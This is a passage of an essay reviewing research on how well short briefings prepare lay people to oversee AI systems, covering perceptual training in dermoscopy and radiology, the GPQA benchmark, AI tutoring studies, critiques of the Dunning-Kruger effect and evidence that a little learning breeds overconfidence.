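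The researchers also tested whether the training changed decisions. They asked the officials to choose between a programme to treat schoolchildren for intestinal worms and one to build school computer labs, and openly recommended the labs. They then showed everyone the results of a randomised trial in which deworming had raised earnings 20 years later. The share of trained officials choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%, while untrained officials barely responded. Only trained officials who had previously underestimated the effect of deworming changed their choices, as expected if they were learning from the trial.

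Mehmood and colleagues describe this effect as appearing six months after the training, which means six months after the officials received the books but only two months after the workshop. A 2023 slide presentation, also called *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, provides some evidence for a longer effect. In it, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer report that in real budget requests a year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend money for policies with evidence from randomised trials, and recommended three times as much. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) did not enter the experiment in a public trial registry until December 2022, after it was over, so outsiders cannot check which outcomes they originally planned to measure.

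These officials were also unusually able learners. All had degrees and had passed an examination that selects about 200 of 15,000 candidates. A housing officer or a member of a citizens' panel might learn less from the same book.

The training made officials less willing to pay for correlational data, such as a comparison of incomes in areas with and without deworming. This reluctance could be unhelpful in an overseer. A city deciding whether to buy an AI system may have no randomised trials of such systems in public offices to consult. If the only evidence is complaint records from other cities, an official who has learned to distrust correlations may dismiss a useful warning.

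### Skin lesions and science questions

People can learn some visual tasks much faster than they can learn to judge research. In dermoscopy, a clinician examines a mark on the skin through a lighted magnifier. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* notes that beginners often do no better with the instrument than with the naked eye until they have had formal training.

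The training can be short because there are few rules. In *Dermoscopy Training Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy of Skin Lesions*, Sawyers, Wigle and colleagues (2020) trained family doctors to use a three-step method. The doctor first looks for unmistakable signs of one of three harmless growths. If there are none, the doctor looks for disorder in the lesion's structure, and then for symmetrical patterns that still suggest cancer.

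In *Dermoscopy Training Course Improves Ophthalmologists' Accuracy*, six eye doctors who had never used dermoscopy took a one-day course on lesions around the eye. They judged 80 lesions a month before the course and a month after it, and their accuracy improved. Six people are too few to estimate how much others would gain, but the result shows that the improvement can last a month.

Larger groups have made modest gains. In the pilot study *Melanoma toolkit for early detection for primary care providers*, 96 people, mostly doctors and nurses, started a training programme and 40 finished it. They classified 82.9% of lesions correctly before the training and 89.0% afterwards, so they made about a third fewer errors. The share who felt confident about identifying melanoma rose from 23.3% to 67.4%. These figures can't show whether confidence grew more than skill, because they are not on the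 same scale. Someone who was right 83% of the time and didn't feel confident may have been too modest. To find out, the researchers would have needed participants to give a probability for each lesion.

A later study, *Melanoma toolkit for early detection for primary care clinicians*, did collect probabilities from clinicians and used them to work out whether each would have sent a lesion for biopsy. The share of correct decisions rose by 5.3 percentage points for malignant lesions and 2.9 for benign ones.

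Most of these learners were clinicians, but people with no medical background can learn similar tasks. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained novices over four sessions to pick which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour. The novices improved, including on X-rays they had not seen before. Practising on 30 images six times worked about as well as practising on 60 images three times. People trained this way learn to recognise a category from examples and may not be able to explain how they do it.

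Non-experts can learn only so much this way. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, the average undergraduate did not reach the accuracy of qualified radiologists, and spent less time on each image. In *Factors related to the performance of laypersons diagnosing pigmented skin cancer* (Beeler, Ziegler and colleagues, 2023), 137 lay people classified 240 skin lesions. More than 90% were right about some lesions, and fewer than 10% were right about others. When a lay person misjudged one of the harder lesions, a second lay person asked to confirm the verdict would usually make the same mistake.

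GPQA is at the other extreme. It is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* notes that highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

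The question writers tried to write questions that a web search wouldn't answer, and they earned bonuses for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong. The result therefore makes capable outsiders look worse at ordinary scientific questions than they are. The non-experts also received no teaching, so GPQA doesn't show how much two days of chemistry lessons would have helped. It does show that general ability and a search engine can be a poor substitute for years of study. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the hardest 198 questions, so a non-expert checking its answers would usually be much worse at such questions than the system is.

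### Regular cues and prompt feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when an experienced person's quick judgment deserves trust. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent, and Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment. They agreed that such judgments deserve trust only if the situation contains cues that reliably indicate what is true or what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with prompt, clear feedback, to learn those cues. They warned that people can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

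In dermoscopy training, students can learn patterns that regularly accompany cancer and check their diagnoses against laboratory results. A doctor in a clinic might see few melanomas in a year and wait weeks for each result, but a teacher with a collection of diagnosed cases can show dozens in an afternoon and give the answer after each one.

The two conditions explain the GPQA result less well. Chemistry is about as regular as any subject. The non-experts did lack practice and feedback, but their larger problem was that they couldn't recognise the relevant cues. Anyone can see a mole's irregular border once a teacher has pointed it out, but a person needs to know a good deal of chemistry to see that a reaction would produce the wrong molecule. When someone plans a briefing, it therefore also matters how much the overseers must know before a cue means anything to them.

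Of the overseers described so far, the housing officer comes closest to meeting all these requirements. If her software ignores the second page of scanned letters, it does so regularly, and she can see the error by opening the file. Her employer could give her fifty old applications with known errors and tell her after each one whether she was right. The feedback gets worse once she is at work, because she may never hear about the errors she missed.

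A recruiter finds out how the people she hired turned out, but not how the people she rejected would have done. She could learn to avoid bad hires and never discover that the software rejects good candidates.

A board makes few decisions, and discrimination spread over thousands of cases may take years to detect. Its members can practise reading test reports with known flaws, but they are unlikely to learn to judge reliably which vendors to trust. Raters who compare chatbot answers get plenty of practice, but they get useful feedback only if someone knows which answer was better. For difficult questions, that means paying an expert, which is the expense lay raters are supposed to avoid.

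### Learning with AI

An AI tutor could give each learner immediate feedback, which might help them learn more in the same two days. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues had 194 Harvard students study one physics topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor. The researchers had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to guide students one step at a time. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. However, they took the test straight after the lesson, so the study didn't measure how long the advantage lasts.

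How much people learn from an AI tutor depends heavily on its design. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice work correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers scored 127% higher on the practice work than students without AI, and about the same on the exam. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that it had hurt their exam performance. If participants in a briefing have an AI to help them, their work during the course is therefore poor evidence of what they have learned.

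Many people would prepare for an unfamiliar subject by asking a chatbot to summarise it. Melumad and Yun compared this with ordinary web search in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (2025). Participants learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who read AI summaries wrote shorter, less original advice with fewer facts than those who used web search, even when both sources contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute this to AI users not having to find and combine the information themselves.

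Advice to a friend is an indirect measure of knowledge, because people may know more than they write down. The finding also doesn't show that web search is enough, since the GPQA non-experts had full access to the web and still fell short. But like the results from Uganda and the medical courses, it suggests that people retain more of what they have had to work on.

### What fades and what transfers

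People seem to remember more of what they learn when they use it. The Ugandan teachers, who had to teach what they learned in their workshop, kept nearly all of their advantage over other teachers for a year, while the parents lost more than half of theirs. An overseer who starts work the week after a briefing may therefore remember much more than a board member who doesn't see a proposal for six months. Many evaluations miss this difference because they test people only at the end of the course.

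Learning transfers most easily to new examples of the same task, as it did with the chest X-rays, and less well to new principles. The Ugandan lessons left out the principle that people may get better after a treatment without the treatment having caused it, but the test included two questions on it. A year later, 36% of the taught children answered both correctly, compared with 27% of the others. That gain was smaller than for most of the principles they had studied. Learning to spot one AI system's errors is therefore likely to be of only limited help with a system that fails differently.

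Better knowledge doesn't always change what people do at work. McCluskey and Lovarini (2005), in *Providing education on evidence-based practice improved knowledge but did not change behaviour*, gave 114 occupational therapists a two-day workshop, followed by eight months of emails, phone calls and a workplace visit. The therapists knew more afterwards, but their activity diaries showed no change in behaviour. The Pakistani officials did change their decisions. This is perhaps because the researchers showed them the relevant trial, whereas the therapists had to find time to look for research themselves. An overseer's employer could likewise show her the system's known errors next to the output she has to check.

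At the end of term, the taught children in Uganda were less likely than the others to say they would find it easy to work out how sure they could be of a research result. A year later, Nsangi and colleagues found little or no difference on that question, and the taught children had become more likely than the others to say that research-based information about treatments was easy to find. Their caution seems to have faded, although they still scored well above the others on the test.

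## What does the Dunning-Kruger effect show?

After any briefing, some people will have understood little of it. If the Dunning-Kruger effect is real, they are also the people least able to notice this, so their employer can't rely on them to ask for help. Kruger and Dunning (1999) published four experiments on the effect in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They argued that people who lack a skill make mistakes and can't see them, because recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as producing one.

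### Jokes, logic and grammar

All the participants were Cornell undergraduates. In the first experiment, 65 of them rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. In the second, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a guide to the law school admission test. In the third, 84 students answered 20 questions on English grammar. Everyone then estimated their rank among fellow students as a percentile, where 50 is average and 99 is the top. After the logic and grammar tests, they also estimated how many questions they had got right.

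Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by test score and compared each quarter's average estimate with its average result. The familiar Dunning-Kruger chart plots these averages. The line for actual rank climbs steeply from the lowest quarter to the highest, while the line for estimated rank is much flatter.

| | Actual rank | Estimated rank | Questions right | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
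| Logic, lowest quarter | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| Logic, highest quarter | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar, lowest quarter | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| Grammar, highest quarter | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

The joke test gave a similar result. The lowest quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average and put themselves at the 58th.

On the logic test, the weakest and strongest students gave almost the same estimate of how many questions they had got right. The class's average estimate was quite accurate, at 13.3 against an average score of 12.9, but individual students had little idea where in the class they stood.

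Four to six weeks after the grammar test, students who had scored in the lowest and highest quarters came back to mark five other students' papers. Strong students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.37 for weak students. After seeing the other papers, the strong students raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did, but the weak students did not lower theirs. Only 36 people took part, but the result suggests that a weaker member of a citizens' panel may not discover her mistakes by listening to better-informed members.

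### Ten minutes of logic training

The fourth experiment is the closest to a briefing, and popular accounts often leave it out. Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten card puzzles. A typical puzzle showed four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Students had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule.

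The lowest-scoring quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten but thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students a training packet on how to solve such puzzles, which took about ten minutes, and gave the other half an unrelated task that took about as long. Everyone then went through their answers, marked each as right or wrong, and estimated their score again.

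Among the students who scored in the lowest quarter, the 19 who were trained cut their estimates of how many puzzles they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while the 18 who were untrained raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The trained students also lowered their estimated rank from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. That was still too high, perhaps because the training showed them that they had failed but not how many others had succeeded.

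Because the study assigned training at random, this is good evidence that teaching people a skill can correct an inflated view of their past work. But the puzzles made that result unusually likely. The whole top quarter got full marks and the lowest quarter got almost nothing, which suggests that students either knew the trick or didn't. A low scorer who learned it could see at once that nearly all her answers were wrong. Similarly, a housing officer who learned that her software ignores the second page of medical letters might be able to go back and find the affected verdicts, but a ten-minute lesson would not show her which letters she had misread herself.

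The students also reassessed only answers they had already given. Kruger and Dunning did not give them new puzzles, so we don't know whether the training left them well calibrated about their next attempt, which is what matters for an overseer about to start work.

Kruger and Dunning took another result as evidence that weak students lack metacognition. Untrained students in the lowest quarter correctly judged whether their answers were right or wrong for an average of only 3.5 out of ten. But a student who got all ten wrong and believes six are right will judge exactly four correctly, however good or bad she is at telling right answers from wrong ones. For people with almost no right answers, the measure mostly reflects their overconfidence, not this ability. A fair test of the ability needs people who got a mixture of right and wrong answers.

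### How the chart can mislead

Suppose that everyone who takes a test guesses that they rank at the 65th percentile, whatever their score.

| Quarter | Average actual rank | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

If people had no insight into their own skill and their self-ratings averaged the 65th percentile in every group, the lowest quarter would overrate itself by 52.5 percentile points and the highest would underrate itself by 22.5. The real logic results are similar, with the lowest quarter overrating itself by 50 points and the highest underrating itself by 18.

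Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They accepted that people at the bottom of a ranking have more room to overrate than to underrate themselves, but argued that a purely statistical effect would produce equally large errors at both ends. In their data, the lowest quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the highest quarter's.

Errors are larger at the bottom than at the top because of the better-than-average tendency, people's habit of placing themselves above the middle. If everyone guessed the 50th percentile, the average error would be 37.5 points in both the bottom and top quartiles. If everyone guessed the 65th, the error would be 15 points larger at the bottom and 15 points smaller at the top. A shared guess of 72.5 would make the bottom error four times the top one.

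Luck adds to the effect through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed or accompanied by less extreme ones. Suppose 1,000 people answer 20 true-or-false questions in a language none of them can read. They know they are guessing, so they all estimate that they got 10 right. By luck alone, the lowest-scoring quarter will average about 7 and the highest about 13. The lowest quarter will look overconfident and the highest too modest, although everyone judged their own ability correctly.

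Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both*, argued that these two causes together explain the 1999 pattern. (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the original paper.) Their replication found no evidence that differences in metacognitive skill accounted for the errors. The mathematician Eric Gaze (2023) goes further. He writes that the original experiments showed only that most people think they are better than average, and that people have an innate ability to gauge what they know. The logic results hardly support that second claim, since the students' estimates were almost unrelated to their scores.

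Researchers can deal with luck by measuring skill separately from the test that people assess themselves on. In a 2022 reply to critics in The Psychologist, David Dunning pointed to a study that sorted students by their grades in earlier courses and still found the effect, though it was somewhat smaller. This is a good answer to the argument from luck, but not to the argument from flat guessing. If everyone guesses 65, the weakest students will overrate themselves most even when the researcher measures their skill perfectly.

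Part of the dispute is about what the name refers to. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) use it for the common finding that poor performers overestimate themselves more than good performers do, and treat Dunning's "dual burden" as one explanation of that finding. An employer may care about the finding whatever explains it. If all her trainees think they caught 14 errors out of 20, the one who caught 9 is the most likely to approve something that should be rejected. The explanation matters when the employer decides what to do. If weak trainees are especially bad at judging their own performance, she should concentrate on them, but if everyone is guessing, the strong ones need feedback too.

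### Does the line bend?

Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked for patterns that would not arise just from luck and from people guessing similar ratings whatever their ability. They asked 929 people to rate their own intelligence, gave them an intelligence test, and plotted the ratings against the scores. If everyone has the same limited insight, self-ratings should rise with test scores along a straight line and scatter around it about equally at every level of ability. If the least able have less insight, the line should be flatter at their end, or their ratings should scatter more widely around it.

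Gignac and Zajenkowski found a straight-line relationship between people's measured intelligence and their own estimates of it. The correlation between measured intelligence and how far people's estimates fell from that line was −0.05, close to zero.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objected to how they converted self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show where they stood compared with other people, and the researchers assigned the boxes IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred exceeds. Hiller thinks someone who ticks box 20 more likely means "better than about 80% of people", which is an IQ of roughly 112. Box 10 became 85, when the person probably meant about 96. If that person's measured IQ were 84.5, the original conversion would give an error of half a point, and Hiller's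 would give 11.5. The original method would hide errors by less able people and exaggerate errors by more able ones.

Hiller had not tested this reading of what people meant, but suggested rerunning the analysis. Gignac and Zajenkowski reran it with Hiller's conversion in their reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), and again found no evidence for the effect. His criticism of the scale may be right, but the scale doesn't explain why the effect was missing from these data.

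Larger samples do show a bend. Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) found a modest one in nationally representative data from the United States. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) used data on 4,429 people from a study of those born in Britain in a single week of 1970. They measured ability by combining up to 18 tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and self-assessment by combining answers to questions such as whether "I am clever" described the respondent. The relationship between the two was weaker among the less able. Girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys of the same ability, but the bend was similar for both.

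The bend is small. A straight line explained 25.0% of the variation in self-assessment and a curve explained 27.6%, a gain of 2.6 percentage points. Adamecz and colleagues describe this as a 10% improvement, which is the relative gain, and contrast it with 1.1% in the American study, so the two results may be closer than the comparison suggests. Hiller's worry about scales also applies here, because most of the questions had only two or three usable answers. They may not have separated children with a low opinion of themselves from those with a very low one, and that alone could flatten the line at the bottom.

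The two sides still disagree. The team at the website Clearer Thinking ran both of Gignac and Zajenkowski's tests on its own data and found the effect, but had doubts about what it meant. *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) describes it in its subtitle as a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population". Even if the effect is real, it accounts for very little of the difference between people who judge themselves well and people who don't.

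### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) instead models how people estimate their scores. In the model, a person starts with an expectation of how able she is, then adjusts it according to how many answers she thinks she got right. She misjudges whether an answer is right with probability ε (epsilon). At 0 she always knows, and at 0.5 her judgment is no better than a coin toss.

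If ε is 0.4, someone who got 4 out of 20 questions right would feel, on average, that she got 8.8 right (60% of her 4 right answers and 40% of her 16 wrong ones). Someone who got 16 right would feel, on average, that she got 11.2 right. The real difference of 12 questions shrinks to a perceived difference of 2.4, so a sensible person gives this evidence little weight and stays close to her original expectation. If most people expect to do fairly well, weak performers will overestimate their scores, even though everyone is equally good at recognising their own errors.

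Jansen and colleagues compared this version of the model with one in which ε depends on the score:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions right)

Here ε₀ is the error rate of someone who got everything wrong, and α is how much lower the rate is for someone who got everything right. If α is above zero, weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as Kruger and Dunning claimed.

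The two versions make nearly identical predictions for quarters of the class and differ mainly at the extremes, so Jansen and colleagues needed far more people than the original experiments had. They repeated the grammar and logic tests online with about 3,500 people each. The second version fit the data better on both tests. The best estimate of ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score in grammar, and from 0.5 to 0.35 in logic.

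This is the best evidence for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, but it also shows that the difference is limited. By these estimates, the weakest logic performers can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones at all, and the strongest still misjudge whether an answer is right about a third of the time. Letting ε vary reduced the model's total squared error by only about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. An improvement this small is enough to rule out chance with thousands of participants but may not be with fewer, and the team's earlier paper, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found "only weak support" for a link between ability and metacognition.

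### How much depends on who is asked, and how

The online group averaged 9.45 out of 20 on the logic test, almost the same as the 9.6 averaged by the lowest quarter of Cornell students, on questions as close to the originals as Jansen and colleagues could obtain. So the students in the "incompetent" group were about as good at logic as an ordinary online participant. Yet on average they thought they had got 14.2 right, while the online group's average estimate was 10.9. Some of that difference arose because bad luck put some students in the lowest quarter. But Cornell students are also used to doing well, and may have expected higher scores. If so, a hospital board of successful professionals may overrate its grasp of an unfamiliar subject more than a randomly chosen citizens' panel would.

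People overrated themselves less overall in the online studies, too. On average, they placed themselves at the 58th percentile in grammar and the 52nd in logic, which they found harder. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people are less likely to rank themselves above others when a task is hard.

The wording of the question may matter as well. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) reports on work by Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith at the University of Nebraska. Over eleven semesters, 1,985 students took a 42-question test on American politics and rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning they could run a presidential campaign. They averaged about 60% on the test and gave themselves modest ratings. About a third chose to take the test first, and their ratings were no lower than those of students who rated themselves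 first. Hall and Smith suggest that people overrate themselves when asked how they did on a particular test, but are humbler about how much they know in general.

Their headline figure, an average overconfidence close to zero, is weaker evidence than it seems. As Dolan describes it, they sorted students into five equal groups by score and compared each student's group with the group for their self-rating. If both rankings come from the same students, the differences must average roughly zero, however highly the students think of themselves. The average also can't show whether the weakest students overrated themselves while the strongest underrated themselves. The modest ratings are still informative, but most people would rate themselves modestly on a scale that ends at running a presidential campaign. Kruger and Dunning also asked students to rate their general ability, but relative to their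 classmates, and the weakest logic students put themselves at the 68th percentile, higher than their estimate for the test.

### What one can say about a briefed overseer

A trainer can expect many participants to overestimate how they did on a test, particularly if they are used to succeeding. The trainer can't use these estimates to identify the weak participants, since the Cornell students who did best and worst on a logic test both thought they had got about 14 questions right. The evidence also doesn't justify treating a confident trainee as probably incompetent, because in all four of the 1999 experiments people who scored higher tended to rate themselves higher, though only slightly in logic.

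The popular drawing of the effect is wrong. It shows confidence rising to a peak, often labelled "Mount Stupid", among people who know almost nothing, then falling and slowly recovering as they learn. The 1999 data contain no such peak. They also come from people of different ability tested at one time, so they can't show how anyone's confidence changes with learning. To find that out, researchers have to follow beginners as they gain experience.

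Kruger and Dunning suggested one way a briefing might create overconfidence. They thought that people overrate themselves only if they know enough to produce an answer that seems right to them. Most people, for example, know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. Similarly, a board member who has never seen a statistical audit of an AI system will probably say that she can't judge one. After two days of teaching she may be able to form an opinion, and she then needs a way to check whether it is sound.

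A trainer could base an exercise for this on the card puzzles. Before the lesson, participants would judge a set of AI outputs and estimate how many they got right. After it, they would mark their own earlier verdicts before seeing the correct answers. Those who had learned to recognise an error they previously missed would find it in their own work. The trainer would also see who still couldn't find their mistakes, and could then test everyone on new outputs, which Kruger and Dunning did not do.

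## Does a little learning make people overconfident?

Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning tracked how beginners' confidence changed as they gained experience with a task. In four of the six studies in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2017), people learned to diagnose illnesses, including invented "zombie diseases", from symptoms. The symptoms were only a rough guide, so even someone who had learned everything there was to learn would sometimes be wrong.

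### Sixty patients

Park's *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning* describes the procedure, in which each participant worked through 60 cases, stated the probability that each answer was correct, and immediately found out whether it was.

Complete beginners were not overconfident, but after only a few cases their confidence rose sharply and overtook their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this the "beginner's bubble". Confidence then levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, before rising again. Park describes the middle phase as a fall in confidence rather than a levelling off, and adds that the gap between confidence and accuracy was still growing at the end, after sixty rounds of prompt feedback.

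Sanchez and Dunning trace the bubble to theories that people built from their first few cases. Suppose, for example, that a trainee has to tell disease A from disease B using eight symptoms, each present in half the patients and unrelated to which disease they have. A particular symptom has a one in 16 chance of matching disease A perfectly in the first four patients, but the chance that at least one of the eight does is about 40%. A trainee who notices such a match has a rule that has worked for every patient so far. She will probably discover the problem within the next few patients, but until then she has some reason to feel sure.

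Park reports the same pattern in a version of the experiment that used payments to reward honest estimates, so money did not make people more realistic. Confidence also changed in much the same way in all six versions he discusses (the original four and two repeats), although accuracy differed between them. People seem to have based their confidence more on how many cases they had seen than on how well they were doing. An overseer who has checked fifty outputs might similarly feel surer than she did after ten, whether or not she has improved.

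In their other two studies, Sanchez and Dunning looked at financial literacy. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose steeply among young adults, levelled off, and rose again late in life, while actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age. This resembles the laboratory pattern, but these studies compared people of different ages, who also grew up in different times. The diagnosis experiments are better evidence because they followed the same people.

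Experience doesn't always make people more overconfident. In the guessing game reported in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, average confidence fell from 60.2% in the first round to 52.8% in the twentieth, close to the players' overall accuracy of 50.3%. Unlike the beginners in the zombie disease study, these players started out overconfident, and the game may have given them little to build a theory on. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017) used a different game, in which the questions got harder and players could double their winnings or quit. It found that people learned to be overconfident faster than they learned how able they were.

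### Five minutes with a symptom sheet

Sanchez and Dunning's participants learned from cases, while people in a briefing mostly learn from a lecture or a handout. Hong, Son and Kim (2026) tested a handout in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*. They randomly assigned 86 American undergraduates to three groups, then asked them to diagnose patients with illnesses such as measles and meningitis. One group got no help, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and the third could consult the sheet throughout.

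For each patient, the students saw one set of symptoms, chose among four diseases and stated their confidence. They repeated this after a second and a third set. In a second experiment with new patients, they could decide after each of the first two diagnoses whether to see more symptoms.

| | No sheet | Sheet for five minutes | Sheet throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, first experiment | 16 points | 33 points | 6 points |
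| Overconfidence, second experiment | 19 points | 31 points | 12 points |
| Asked for more after the first symptoms | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Asked for more after the second symptoms | 45% | 33% | 61% |

The students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were the most overconfident and the least likely to ask for more information. In the first experiment, they were also about 9 percentage points less accurate than the students with no sheet, which accounts for over half of their extra overconfidence. In the second, accuracy did not clearly differ, so their extra overconfidence came mainly from higher confidence. Asking for more information protects an overseer against mistakes, and the short briefing made people less willing to ask.

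Hong and colleagues call the third group "expert-like" and conclude that deeper knowledge reduces overconfidence. But those students could look things up; they had not studied for longer or learned more. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a two-week course would be safer than a two-hour one, though it does give employers a reason to let overseers consult their course notes while they work.

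The study has other weaknesses. All the students came from one college, the same people took part in both experiments, and each experiment had only six patients per person. Hong and colleagues also registered their hypotheses after collecting the data. The study would be worth repeating with AI outputs in place of patients, since that would take an afternoon.

Learning more about a case can have a similar effect to learning more about a subject. Hong and colleagues describe an older experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians diagnosed one patient in stages. With each new batch of history and test results, the clinicians became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. In Hong and colleagues' own study, overconfidence did not rise clearly from stage to stage. Still, a caseworker who feels surer after reading a thicker file should not assume she is more likely to be right.

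### Familiar with things that don't exist

A course can also make people overestimate how much they know. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning asked students whether they recognised finance terms, some of which the researchers had invented. Students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed more knowledge of the invented terms than students who had taken a different class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about those terms, even when the researchers gave them incentives.

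The same thing happened in a course on psychology and law. Dunning said in a 2025 talk, published as Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, that 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of legal concepts that he and his colleagues had made up. Some of the difference from the comparison class remained two years later.

Students choose their classes, so those who took finance may have been different to begin with. Atir and Dunning therefore ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to a short introduction to GPS or an introduction to another subject. Those who had learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers adjusted for test scores.

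Atir and Dunning give two reasons why a little learning can make people overconfident. People who have taken an introductory course see themselves as more expert, and they know enough to guess a plausible meaning for an unfamiliar term. If a vendor mentions the tool's "recursive bias margin", a meaningless term, a board member who has just learned what training data and false positives are might nod, though before the course she would probably have asked what it meant.

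This is close to the situation of a lay overseer after a briefing. The GPS experiments assigned the training at random, so they are some of the best evidence that short teaching can itself cause overconfidence. But not every course has this effect. Among students taking introductory political science, knowledge and confidence moved closer together over a semester.

### The middle of the scale

In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence and negative attitudes* (2023), Simone Lackner and colleagues used four large surveys from Europe and the United States, spanning thirty years. Respondents answered questions about scientific facts and could choose "don't know". The researchers treated a tendency to answer wrongly instead of choosing "don't know" as a sign of overconfidence. By this measure, overconfidence peaked among people with intermediate knowledge.

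An earlier version of the work, by Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, explains the measure in detail. It used only the European data, from 84,469 interviews in 34 countries between 1989 and 2005, with 13 true-or-false questions. If *k* is the share of questions a person got right and *c* is confidence, the curve that fitted the data was roughly

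c = −k² + 2k + 0.1

If we read *c* as the share of questions a person was willing to answer, the share answered wrongly is *c* − *k*. By this formula, people who got nothing right gave wrong answers to about 10% of the questions and said "don't know" to the other 90%, while people who got half right gave wrong answers to about 35% and said "don't know" to only 15%. The formula fails near the top of the scale, where it gives values of *c* above 1, but people who score that high can't give many wrong answers anyway.

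The true-or-false format may explain some of this peak. Suppose two people don't know any of the 13 answers. The first says "don't know" every time and gets none right and none wrong. The second guesses every time and can expect to get six or seven right and the rest wrong. They know equally little, but the survey would place the first at the bottom of the knowledge scale with no overconfidence, and the second in the middle with a lot of it. Guessing freely tends to move people away from the bottom, so those left there will mostly be cautious.

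Like the Dunning-Kruger charts, the surveys compare different people and don't follow anyone over time, so even with a perfect test they could not show that learning had made anyone overconfident. People in the middle may have had different schooling, or they may be bolder, and so both pick up more facts and guess more readily. The surveys are consistent with the beginner's bubble, but they alone can't show that a briefing would push people into it.

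### Knowing least and feeling surest

Lackner and colleagues also found that people with intermediate knowledge and high confidence had the least positive attitudes towards science. In research on particular controversies, the problem appears among people who know less. In 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the strongest opponents of genetically modified food knew the least about the science and thought they knew the most. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), Light, Fernbach and colleagues reported five studies covering seven issues on which scientists largely agree, as well as attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and measures such as masks. Again, the people most opposed to the consensus had the lowest scores and rated their own knowledge highest.

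These results don't necessarily conflict with the surveys. Lackner and colleagues measured confidence by whether people answered factual questions or ticked "don't know", while Light and colleagues asked people how much they thought they knew. Someone can rate her understanding of vaccines highly and still tick "don't know" when asked about electrons.

But high self-ratings are not limited to opponents. In *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who thought they knew more about genetically modified food were more likely to accept that it was safe. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* links high self-rated understanding to extreme attitudes more generally. People may judge how much they know partly by how strongly they feel.

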